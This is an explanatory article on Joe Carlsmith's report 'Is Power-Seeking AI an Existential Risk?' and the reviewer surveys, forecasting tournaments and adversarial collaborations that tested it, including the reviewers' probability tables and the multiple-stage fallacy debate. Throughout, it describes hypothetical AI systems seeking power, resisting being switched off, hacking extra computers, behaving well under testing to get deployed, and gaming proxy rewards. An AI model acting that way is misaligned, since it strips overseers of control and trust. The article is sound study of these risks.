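# Commissioned reviews and adversarial collaborations that tested arguments for existential risk from AI

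## The argument under test and the ways it was tested

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems could drive humanity extinct or permanently deprive it of control over its future. Between 2021 and 2023, four projects asked outsiders how likely that is and why. Two had reviewers assess the same written argument and give their own probability for each premise. The other two asked forecasters and specialists about the conclusion without using that text.

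The argument under test comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a long report by Joe Carlsmith, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that funds work on AI risk among other causes. Carlsmith divided a worry that others had voiced for years into six claims and gave each a probability. He set a deadline of 2070 so that many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. These choices made the argument unusually easy to disagree with precisely. He also left out some features of earlier versions that critics had attacked. His argument does not require AI capabilities to leap ahead overnight, or one system to take over the world alone. He follows the philosopher Toby Ord in using "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction.

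### The kind of AI system at issue

Carlsmith limits this worry to what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political or military strategy, and persuasion. It need not match humans at everything, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. Carlsmith deliberately set this threshold low and warns that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening.

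Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, qualifies because it chooses moves by modelling where they lead. A thermostat does not qualify, and neither does a language model that writes out a business plan on request, unless it writes the plan to achieve an objective of its own.

A strategically aware planner makes its plans using a model of the world good enough to work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo does not meet this condition because it models only the game of Go.

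Carlsmith calls the behaviour of such a system "misaligned" only if it is unintended and comes from a flaw in the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price also behaves in an unintended way, but through incompetence. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power only to town A when its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. This is misaligned and may badly harm town B, but engineers can step in and fix it. He is more worried about cases where the system also hacks into extra computers to serve town A better, or resists attempts to take it off the grid. This is misaligned power-seeking, which means gaining or keeping power in ways the designers did not intend, because of a flaw in the objectives.

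The usual reason given for expecting a system with a flawed objective to seek power is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it survives, keeps its objectives unchanged, becomes more capable and controls more resources. Carlsmith applies the thesis to APS systems, claiming that if one of them plans strategically in pursuit of a problematic objective, it will by default seek power in unintended ways on at least some of the inputs it could receive.

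His best-known illustration is an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to move the objects to their own advantage, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. This is weak evidence about future systems because the agents trained in a toy environment and nobody tried to train them not to grab resources, whereas a worried developer would.

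Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might instil habits of thought that steer a system away from power-seeking plans even when its objectives are otherwise flawed. He also considers the objection that many intelligent humans show little appetite for power, and replies that people hold back largely because power takes a lot of effort to get and because ethics and law restrain them. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, even though most would not devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company. This is a fair point about incentives, but it leaves open how well training could supply the restraint. Carlsmith lists this part of the argument among the places where its abstractions are most likely to mislead.

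### The six premises

With those terms in place, the argument of Carlsmith runs as follows. Each premise is conditional on all the ones before it.

1. *Timelines.* By 2070 it will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. *Incentives.* There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. *Alignment Difficulty.* It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
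4. *High-Impact Failures.* Some deployed APS systems will in fact meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways because of problems with their objectives, where "high-impact" means something like more than $1 trillion of damage between them, in 2021 dollars.
5. *Disempowerment.* Some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
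6. *Catastrophe.* That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave Timelines a probability of 65% and discussed it only briefly. He cited a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which put more than 65% on "transformative" AI by 2070, forecasts on the public platform Metaculus, and surveys of AI experts. The experts' answers varied widely with the wording of the question. They gave medians above 30% or above 50% for machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2066, but 3% or 10% for the full automation of labour by the same year.

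He put Incentives at 80%, mainly because running a company or a research programme seems to require planning with a broad picture of the world, and people will pay for systems that can do it. Incentives also covers cases where nobody wants an agent as such, including when the cheapest way to automate a task happens to produce a strategic planner, or when planning emerges as an unwanted by-product of training. But translating text or classifying proteins does not obviously require agency, and much of the economy might run on specialised tools.

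Alignment Difficulty, at 40%, contains the technical part of the argument. Developers usually train a system towards a proxy, which correlates with what they want but can also be satisfied without it. An AI rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the measure of success is perfect. If it is trained to leave mazes whose exits all bear a green arrow, it may learn to look for green arrows, and then walk away from the exit when the arrow is moved. Carlsmith stresses that a sufficiently capable system would probably understand what people want from it, and that the hard part is getting it to pursue that for its own sake. Building systems that care only about the short term would give them less reason to accumulate power, but this is only a partial remedy because businesses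 and governments have long-term projects that they will want to hand over to AI.

The premise only compares levels of difficulty. Even if safe systems are hard to build, developers might not deploy unsafe ones. If engineers could not build reliable aircraft, there would probably be very little flying rather than a steady run of crashes. The High-Impact Failures premise, put at 65%, covers the step from difficulty to actual harm. Competition between developers, harms that fall on outsiders, the number of actors able to deploy such systems, and the possibility that a system behaves well under testing in order to get deployed all raise that figure. The trillion-dollar threshold is a rough gauge of seriousness, equal to about 1% of world economic output in 2021. Many separate failures can together meet it, so the premise does not require a single great disaster.

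Disempowerment, at 40%, covers the whole step from a trillion dollars of damage to the permanent loss of human control, which is still an enormous one. Weaker systems may well misbehave first and alarm people into fixing the problem or banning the product. Humans would also be competing with the systems for power, possibly with help from other AI. The question is whether such correction would keep pace with systems that are actively working against it. Carlsmith contrasts these systems with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but is not *trying* to spread.

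Carlsmith put the probability that an AI takeover would be a catastrophe at 95%. The remaining 5% covers the possibility that AI systems take over and the future goes well anyway. He is concerned with disempowerment imposed by systems that people have lost control of, and does not assume that humans should hold power forever.

Because each figure is conditional on the earlier premises, the probability that all six hold is their product.

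| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Hence the headline figure of about 5%, which he raised to over 10% in May 2022. Two of the six numbers do most of the work of keeping it small. With Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment both at 100% and everything else unchanged, the product would be 32%. So a reviewer who moves either of those two a long way moves the answer a long way, while arguing about Catastrophe can hardly raise it at all. (Whether it is wise to multiply a chain like this in the first place became a dispute of its own.)

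The 5% estimate covers only a disaster caused by 2070 by deployed AI systems that seek power because of flawed objectives. It excludes deliberate misuse of AI and any takeover after 2070, so it isn't directly comparable with estimates of AI risk in general.

### Three ways of bringing in outsiders

A commissioned review is a written critique that a report's author or funder requests from an outsider. It resembles academic peer review, except that no independent editor picks the critics or judges whether their objections are valid. Carlsmith's reviewers wrote comments and also gave their own probabilities for the premises in a survey, so readers can see where each critic disagrees with him and by how much. The method is well suited to finding flaws in an argument but poorly suited to measuring what informed people think on average, since the sample is small and whoever commissions the reviews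 chooses it.

Superforecasters bring a different qualification, which is that they finished at the top of earlier forecasting tournaments. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, and his team identified the first of them in geopolitical contests that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Good Judgment rates their accuracy with Brier scores in *The Superforecasters' Track Record*. In its simplest form, for a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Over hundreds of questions, Brier scores separate skill from luck quite well, but they can only be calculated for questions that have resolved. Most of the questions behind the superforecasters' reputation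 resolved within about a year, and nobody's forecasts for 2070 can be scored yet.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree decide together what evidence would test their views, then look for it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed the idea with two colleagues, Mellers and Hertwig. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), Hertwig and Kahneman agreed on experiments to settle a dispute about errors in probability judgement, with Mellers as arbiter. They thought the method was new, but an *Erratum* (2001) later that year acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already done much the same thing.

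Psychologists can run an experiment that both sides have agreed on, but no such experiment exists for AI catastrophe. The participants therefore have to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk, preferably ones that resolve soon.

### The four exercises

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, commissioned or funded three of the four.

- December 2021: the commissioned reviews. Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, published the first batch on 16 December and added two more reviews in 2022 and 2023. Open Philanthropy solicited them. Twelve are public; a further reviewer, an academic economist, declined to publish.
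- June to October 2022: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT. Tetlock's research team recruited for it under an earlier name, in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, and the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, released the results. Open Philanthropy did not fund the tournament specifically, according to Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. It recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research in December 2022, and gave the write-up a $75,000 prize in September 2023.
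- May 2023: the superforecaster review of Carlsmith's report. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, ran it with 21 superforecasters and published it that October. Open Philanthropy paid for it through a contract of $231,000, which also covered forecasts of when artificial general intelligence would arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe.
- 2023: the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, 11 concerned about the risk and 11 skeptical of it, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, reported what happened. Open Philanthropy supported the project with a grant of $150,000.

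## The twelve reviewers' probabilities and the effect of multiplying them

Open Philanthropy sent Carlsmith's draft to twelve reviewers from several fields. Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are academic philosophers. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland forecast AI progress, Ben Garfinkel studied AI governance, Neel Nanda worked on AI safety, and Leopold Aschenbrenner had written about economic growth and existential risk. Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers are among the most pessimistic about controlling advanced AI. The other two, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist, stayed anonymous.

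Some of the reviewers already knew the argument well. Carlsmith thanks Garfinkel and Soares in his acknowledgements for comments on earlier drafts. Garfinkel wrote in his review that the report would have shifted his views more if he hadn't already come across many of its points.

### The survey

Reviewers read the draft, then filled in Open Philanthropy's questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*. The first questions were about the report as a whole, including whether the project made sense, what its main argument was, and what seemed unclear or unconvincing. The next questions covered each step of the argument, with room for objections and probabilities. Open Philanthropy told reviewers that short answers were fine and that it wanted only "a loose sense of your epistemic relationship to the claim", since even a rough number is clearer than a word like "plausible". It also asked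 for an overall probability of catastrophe by 2070, counting only scenarios in which all six premises hold.

The arrangement was friendly. Reviewers returned their answers to a colleague of Carlsmith's, who planned to pass them on to him by default, and they could email or call Carlsmith himself while they read. They also had his numbers in front of them when they chose their own, and people's estimates tend to drift towards a figure they have just seen. Four reviewers gave exactly his 80% for Incentives, and Aschenbrenner matched him on three premises out of six. (Then again, 80% is a round number that several people might have picked anyway.)

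Carlsmith published the completed reviews with his replies in blue, along with a table of everyone's probabilities and main objections. Lifland and Levinstein wrote their reviews later than the rest and could read the earlier ones. Lifland cites Soares in support of his own main complaint, so their reviews aren't fully independent. Outsiders don't know whether the economist's unpublished review would have raised or lowered the numbers.

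### The numbers

The overall estimates run from 0.00002%, about one in five million, to more than 77%.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% (unclear) | 50% | no answer | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% (perhaps misread) | <0.001% |
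| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
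| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | left out | 95%, given Timelines only | 95% for the last three premises together | (merged) | (merged) | >77% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| *Median without Soares and Anonymous 2* | 65% | 80% | 57.5% | 64% | 57% | 90% | 2.75% |

Two of the rows aren't directly comparable with the rest. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) used a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, which leaves out Incentives and combines the last three premises. His 95% for Alignment Difficulty is therefore not conditional on strong incentives to build APS systems, and his second 95% covers everything from the first serious failure to the end of human control.

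Anonymous 2's answers are harder to interpret. The Timelines answer might mean more than 99% or more than 0.99%. Read literally, the Catastrophe answer means that if AI systems permanently disempowered nearly everyone, this would almost certainly *not* be a catastrophe. The reviewer was more likely estimating the unconditional probability of catastrophe. Even without the Catastrophe answer, the answers on Incentives and Disempowerment keep the product below 0.5%.

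The other ten reviewers answered roughly the same questions. Their median probabilities for Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, the two premises that lower Carlsmith's estimate most, were higher than his. Multiplying the median probabilities for all the premises gives a risk of about 10%, yet the median overall estimate is under 3%, and six of the ten reviewers' estimates were below Carlsmith's 5%.

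This happened because most of the reviewers strongly doubted some step, but not the same one. Wallace gave 10% to Timelines and 95% to High-Impact Failures, while Anonymous 1 gave them 90% and 10%, and both ended at about 2%. Across the ten reviewers, the lowest probability fell on five different premises, all except Catastrophe. One low probability is enough to make the product of six low, so a panel can look quite skeptical of the conclusion while agreeing on very little about what is wrong with the argument.

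### Where the spread comes from

Since each estimate is a product of probabilities, dividing one reviewer's probabilities by another's shows how much each premise contributes to the gap between their estimates. Kokotajlo is the most pessimistic reviewer who gave probabilities for all six premises, so the table below divides his figures by those of the three most optimistic reviewers whose answers are comparable.

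| Premise | Kokotajlo ÷ Thorstad | Kokotajlo ÷ Garfinkel | Kokotajlo ÷ Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 1.03 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Incentives | 4.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 750 | 5 | 1.9 |
| High-Impact Failures | 3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Disempowerment | 190 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| All six multiplied | about 2 million | 108 | 84 |

Kokotajlo and Thorstad agree almost perfectly about when APS systems will be feasible and whether losing control to them would be a catastrophe. Their answers on Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment differ by a combined factor of 142,500, while their answers on the other four premises differ by a combined factor of about 14. If Thorstad had given Carlsmith's 40% for both Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment and kept the rest of his answers, his final probability would have been 0.7%, close to Aschenbrenner's and Garfinkel's.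 In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) continues to criticise the thesis behind this part of the argument, arguing that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes it in a strong enough form.

Without Thorstad and Anonymous 2, the estimates run from 0.4% to more than 77%, a factor of about 190, and no single premise dominates the disagreement. Alignment Difficulty contributes most to the gap between Kokotajlo and Garfinkel, while Disempowerment contributes most to the gap between Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner. Timelines hardly matters in the comparison with Thorstad, but it accounts for a factor of about three in both of these gaps and nearly eight in the gap between Kokotajlo and Wallace, where it contributes more than any other premise.

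Carlsmith's own estimates span much of this range. When he tried low-end and high-end values for his premises, the product came out between about 1% and 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Six of the twelve reviewers' probabilities also fall between roughly 1% and 40%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland all suspected that the six-premise format lowered estimates, whatever the merits of the premises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, named the suspected error the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares gave the example of the election forecaster Nate Silver, who broke Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and rated his chances too low.

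The multiplication itself is sound. By the chain rule for conditional probabilities,

P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5),

where the bar means "given that". This is a theorem, and it holds however strongly the premises are correlated. So if the answer comes out too low, somebody has put in numbers that are too low, and the question is why a long chain would tempt people to do that.

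One reason is that conditioning is hard. Someone can easily write "given premises 1 to 4" and then estimate premise 5 as it looks from today's world. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments and companies will handle dangerous AI badly. If they do, each of six bad steps has an 80% chance of happening, and if they handle it well, each has a 20% chance. Seen from today, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. But each step that happens is evidence that AI is being handled badly, so the correct conditional probabilities rise from 50% for the first step to 68%, 76%, 79%, 80% and 80% for the rest. Their product is 13%, more than eight times as high.

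Soares makes the same point without the arithmetic. He argues that the future usually surprises people, so if the first couple of stages that someone named in advance do happen, that person's reasoning was probably at least partly right, and the later stages deserve much more confidence than they did at the start.

Forecasters are also reluctant to go to extremes. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will give probabilities near 50%, which pushes the product towards 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Soares observes that Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of these two figures, and worries that it mostly reflects the format. The match doesn't prove much, since Carlsmith's individual figures range from 40% to 95% and he gives a reason for each. But avoiding extremes can still limit the result, because a reviewer who refuses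 on principle to go above 95% for any premise can't get past 74% on a six-premise argument, however strong the case.

Carlsmith concedes that the premises leave out some routes to catastrophe, and he calls his figure a lower bound. Somebody might release a dangerous system by accident, even though it didn't look attractive to deploy, or build one out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive. A system that falls short of the APS definition might also seek power. He would add "a percentage point or two" for all such cases. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, also described the 5% as a lower bound, because the six claims together carry a fair number of assumptions. Lifland was more pessimistic about catastrophes outside the six premises, giving 30% for catastrophe by way of the premises and 35–40% for any catastrophe caused by AI, including kinds that don't involve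 power-seeking.

The product covers only catastrophes in which all six premises hold, so the omitted routes don't make it wrong. But readers will be misled if they take 5% for the whole risk from power-seeking AI.

Kokotajlo shows how the first two problems play out in practice. His six answers multiply to about 44%, but he states 65%. In the comments under the reviews that Carlsmith published, he explains that his real view is more pessimistic than the product, for reasons to do with the multiple-stage fallacy. It doesn't take much to close the gap. If he keeps Timelines at 77%, the other five premises have to average about 97% instead of his 89%. Most people would struggle to say what distinguishes an 89% feeling from a 97% feeling about events decades away, and yet over five premises this is worth 21 percentage points. (The match isn't exact, since Carlsmith's table allows the overall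 figures to come from somewhere other than the premises, and part of the 65% may belong to routes that the premises omit.)

Even Garfinkel, one of the most optimistic reviewers, noticed the same thing. The probabilities he assigned to the premises multiplied to 0.4%. He was surprised that the result was so small and said he would have predicted something closer to a couple of per cent, roughly five times as much. He was open to the idea that the long chain of premises had biased his estimate downwards, even if the argument does need many things to be true. Carlsmith replied that he was open to it too, and was thinking about how to deal with it.

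Soares noticed it too. He thought the 77% from his three premises was a bit too low, partly because of the fallacy and partly because of omitted routes, but he didn't say by how much.

The other reviewers' answers are little help in checking the effect of multiplying, because wherever they can be multiplied, the product equals or very nearly equals the reviewer's overall figure. These reviewers may have seen no conflict between the two, or they may have calculated the overall figure by multiplying. Good Judgment's later survey of superforecasters filled this gap: it included a question about whether the forecaster's product differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

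### Does catastrophe need six things to go wrong, or survival need several to go right?

Soares objects more fundamentally to the argument's structure than to its number of steps. Carlsmith makes catastrophe the conjunctive outcome, so six things must all happen and humanity escapes if any one of them fails. Soares thinks survival is the outcome that needs several things to go right. He sketches an argument in which reaching 2070 alive requires all three of the following: at least 20 years to prepare, a technical problem that turns out to be pretty easy, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares says these are not his own numbers. He uses them to show that the same modest uncertainty yields a small chance of doom in one format and a large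 chance in the other.

Carlsmith had tried to guard against framing effects by restating his premises positively, as ways in which things could turn out fine, and this version gave about 95% for avoiding catastrophe. Soares objected that this is the same calculation with each premise negated. Any one of the six lucky breaks is enough to avoid catastrophe, so modest uncertainty about each pushes the total towards 63 in 64. Carlsmith replied that he was concerned with a different bias: people think it virtuous to be skeptical, so they give low probabilities to whatever claim they see. That fairly describes the purpose of the positive version, but it doesn't answer Soares's objection.

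Carlsmith's main answer is that some arguments really are conjunctive, such as the prediction that next New Year's Day you will win the lottery and then, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Splitting that prediction into parts and multiplying their probabilities is the right approach, and anyone who refused because long chains are suspect would get a silly answer. So there can't be a general rule against many stages. Carlsmith thinks one instead needs the judgement to divide an argument in the right places and, where some underlying factor ties several premises together, to make that factor a premise. He thinks three premises is close to the minimum for this argument: AI arrives by 2070, alignment is a non-trivial problem, and humanity fails to solve it and loses everything. Reasonable people can doubt each of those for separate reasons. He had also warned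 in the report that reducing an argument to very few premises can hide how many things must be true for it to hold.

He also identified the weak point of the survival argument, its claim that humanity "needs" all three conditions. Humanity would have *some* chance if AI arrived within 20 years, and a mediocre research community might well solve an easy version of the problem. If survival is certain when all three conditions hold, which has a probability of 22.5%, and impossible otherwise, humanity's total chance is 22.5%. With the same certainty when all three hold, a 30% chance of surviving otherwise raises the total to 46%, and a 60% chance raises it to 69%. The total would match Carlsmith's 95% only if the chance of surviving without all three were about 94%.

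Carlsmith's own premises don't have this problem in the same form because they end in catastrophe by definition. If his conditional probabilities are right, their product is a lower bound on the risk. The survival argument gives an upper bound on humanity's chances only if each condition is necessary, which is roughly what Soares and Carlsmith already disagreed about. Reversing the format therefore doesn't settle the disagreement, but it is useful because it requires an optimist to explain how humanity survives when preparation is short or research is sloppy. Carlsmith said that he found the framing helpful and wanted to work out a version he could endorse.

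### Lifland's win conditions

Lifland reached a similar worry by analogy with board games. Good players of strategy games often think in terms of win conditions, which are positions that would make them confident of winning even though the game isn't over. For AI, the final win condition would be a world in which aligned APS systems exist and the chance of anybody creating a dangerous misaligned one is close to zero. A more modest one might combine an agreement among the leading developers to slow down, weaker AI systems that watch for dangerous ones, and a lot of alignment research done with the help of non-APS AI.

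Lifland accepts that asking for the probability of catastrophe should in principle give the same answer. In practice, he thinks, it leads people to picture a particular AI system or group of systems and ask how likely those are to take over. He thinks they should ask how likely the world is to reach a point where no actor will deploy a system that takes over. If a hundred developers each have a 1% chance of releasing such a system, and their failures are independent, the chance that none of them does is only 37%. Very high probabilities for some premises may therefore be right, even though they feel overconfident. Following this logic, Lifland put High-Impact Failures at 90% and Disempowerment at 80%, so the product of his probabilities matched his overall figure, unlike Kokotajlo's.

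The idealised case of a hundred developers favours Lifland. Real failures wouldn't be independent, because an early disaster would change what everyone else does, and the number of groups able to build frontier systems might stay small. Carlsmith replied that asking whether humanity reaches a good stable state widens the scope to include human misuse of aligned AI, mediocre futures with no obvious catastrophe, and every existential risk unrelated to AI. He agreed that reaching a state where no actor deploys a system that disempowers humanity is important, and that the report could perhaps have stressed it more. Lifland granted that the other risks were out of scope but maintained, correctly, that one can ask which states are stable enough to avoid catastrophe without asking which are ideal. Carlsmith's reply doesn't answer this point.

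### How much of the disagreement the format explains

Soares ran a small test on himself. The three-premise version gave him 77%. When he tried the six-premise version off the cuff, he answered 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. The longer format lowered his estimate, as he had predicted, even though he was on guard against the effect, but only by about a tenth. His estimate on those six premises is still more than thirteen times Carlsmith's, mostly because he gives 90% to Alignment Difficulty and 95% to Disempowerment, while Carlsmith gives 40% to each.

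Carlsmith did a comparable check with a three-premise version. He gave the premises 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This agreement is less informative than it looks, because he deliberately made his answers consistent across the versions and admits that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith explained the gap between them differently. He puts some weight on a favourable answer to each of many questions: how easy alignment is, how fast capabilities grow, how competently the world responds, and whether the whole way of thinking about agents is confused. He therefore gives a substantial probability to "no" on premise after premise where Soares is above 90%, "and this adds up". Multiplying the probabilities is appropriate if the questions are independent. Carlsmith argues that some are, because the difficulty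 of alignment has no obvious causal connection with when APS systems arrive or how well society copes. He does see the questions as linked by general incompetence, a very fast takeoff in capabilities, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about AI in general.

The correlation is most plausible between High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment. If AI systems have seized enough power to do a trillion dollars of damage, and the world has failed to prevent it, they have already shown much of what they would need to go further. Carlsmith told Soares that he had been thinking of revising his Disempowerment figure to reflect this. Raising it from 40% to 80% without changing his other probabilities would double his overall estimate to about 10%.

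So the objection holds, but its effect is limited. Three reviewers reported that multiplying their premises gave a lower figure than their direct judgement. The direct figure was higher by a factor of about one and a half for Kokotajlo and about five for Garfinkel, and Soares did not quantify his gap. Corrections of that size would raise Carlsmith's 5% to between 8% and 25%. Two people's figures about themselves are weak evidence, but they suggest that the products are somewhat too low. Even the larger correction would leave Carlsmith's estimate far below Soares's. Most of the difference between the two comes from disagreement about AI and human institutions, which would remain however the premises were arranged.

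The lowest estimate is the one that most suggests a failure to condition. Thorstad's 0.5% for Disempowerment is supposed to assume that alignment has turned out to be much harder than misalignment, which he considers 0.1% likely, and that misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Anyone who had given it those odds would have been badly wrong about AI once already and should be much less sure about what comes next. Still, replacing the 0.5% with Tarsney's 50% only raises Thorstad's overall figure to 0.002%, or about one in 45,000. His optimism depends mainly on the 0.1% for Alignment Difficulty, and changing that number would take an argument about how AI systems come to have goals.

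## What the reviewers objected to and how Carlsmith replied

Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner gave almost the same overall probability, 0.4% and 0.5%, for nearly opposite reasons. In Open Philanthropy's questionnaire, Garfinkel wrote that he found the discussion of instrumental convergence least convincing. Aschenbrenner, who returned the same questionnaire in August 2021, accepted Carlsmith's figures for Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures, but thought people would stop misbehaving systems long before they took over. Many of the other reviewers' objections concern one of these two points, on one side or the other.

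### Timelines, Incentives and what counts as an APS system

The reviewers who expected a long wait disagreed partly about what kind of system was being forecast. Aschenbrenner gave APS systems by 2070 only 25%, well below his probability for human-level AI in general, because he thought long-range strategic planning would be much harder to build than a human-level language model. He was optimistic partly because he expected the dangerous planners to come last, when people would already have plenty of experience with other very capable systems and could use those to help align the planners. Carlsmith agreed that the planning would need to be sophisticated and that a human-level language model might not be capable of it, but he was forecasting something more advanced than such a model. Neither of them said much about how long after the other very capable systems the planners would arrive.

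On Incentives, Aschenbrenner supported Carlsmith, arguing that AI limited to answering questions would probably still need people to work alongside it. Explosive economic growth may therefore require systems that plan and act for themselves, and the rewards for building those would be enormous. According to Carlsmith's summary, Anonymous 1 thought that demand for machine learning might slow instead.

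Several reviewers had trouble with the definition of an APS system. Thorstad wanted more clarity about agentic planning and about how much strategic awareness a system needs. Lifland also asked about strategic awareness, and Anonymous 2 was hesitant about the whole definition. Garfinkel asked what follows from a system's ability to plan. He thinks of planning as a way of improving a policy, the rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. A system can improve its policy by trying things out in the real world or in a simulation, and people tend to call this planning when the simulation runs inside the system, as in AlphaGo.

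On this view, learning and planning can lead to the same behaviour. A chess program that plays enough games will learn to protect its queen without ever looking ahead. So planning doesn't by itself make a system more inclined to seek power. But it does reduce the real-world experience a system needs, and it can hide what the system is learning. People would stop a system that had to learn to take over the world by trial and error before it got far.

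Carlsmith replied that he used "planning" differently, to mean that a system decides how to act by predicting the effects of its actions, whether or not this changes its policy. A system could learn how to plan by trial and error, and then plan things that nobody had rewarded. He also doubted that learning alone could replace planning in practice. For example, an agent that had to build a working car from the unfamiliar materials of a new planet, against a deadline, would need to think ahead.

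Garfinkel and Carlsmith use the word in different senses for much of this exchange. Carlsmith's argument needs his own sense, because a system that models the effects of its actions could notice that power would help it. Garfinkel's point about visibility still holds under that definition, and it becomes important later. He was also unsure whether planning would emerge by itself in large models, and thought the best evidence would be models that perform dramatically better when they have more time to think. The "reasoning" models that developers have released since 2024 do this.

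Garfinkel also worried that the definition covers both single models and large collections of models, which are very different. Large networks of people and machines do many of the tasks on Carlsmith's list, such as engineering. Thousands of people with different skills developed the International Space Station, for example. If AI takes over such work, the "system" might be a loose collection of thousands of models, and the design of institutions might then be a better guide to its behaviour than human psychology. The way the models interact could cause problems even if no single model had dangerous goals. Garfinkel was more optimistic about that kind of world, partly because he thought keeping humans in the loop would be more effective there.

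Carlsmith largely agreed. He said that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who predicts its behaviour by imagining a very big human will often be wrong. But he thought that developers who have to train basic cognitive skills into a model, because they can't write them by hand, will probably also struggle to assemble complex skills from parts they understand. Most of the cognition would still happen inside the trained parts. Modularity would help only if it made the whole system easier to understand or control. That is a fair condition, but neither he nor the reviewer could say it would be met.

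### Whether builders would have to understand motives first

Wallace gave Alignment Difficulty 30% because, by Carlsmith's summary, he suspects that understanding an AI's goals and motivations is closely connected with knowing how to build an APS system at all, and doubts that people will teach such systems their goals by anything as crude as training data. Anonymous 1 similarly suggested that developers might need better control over how AI systems make decisions before they can make them more capable. If that's right, developers would have to solve much of the alignment problem before they could build dangerous systems.

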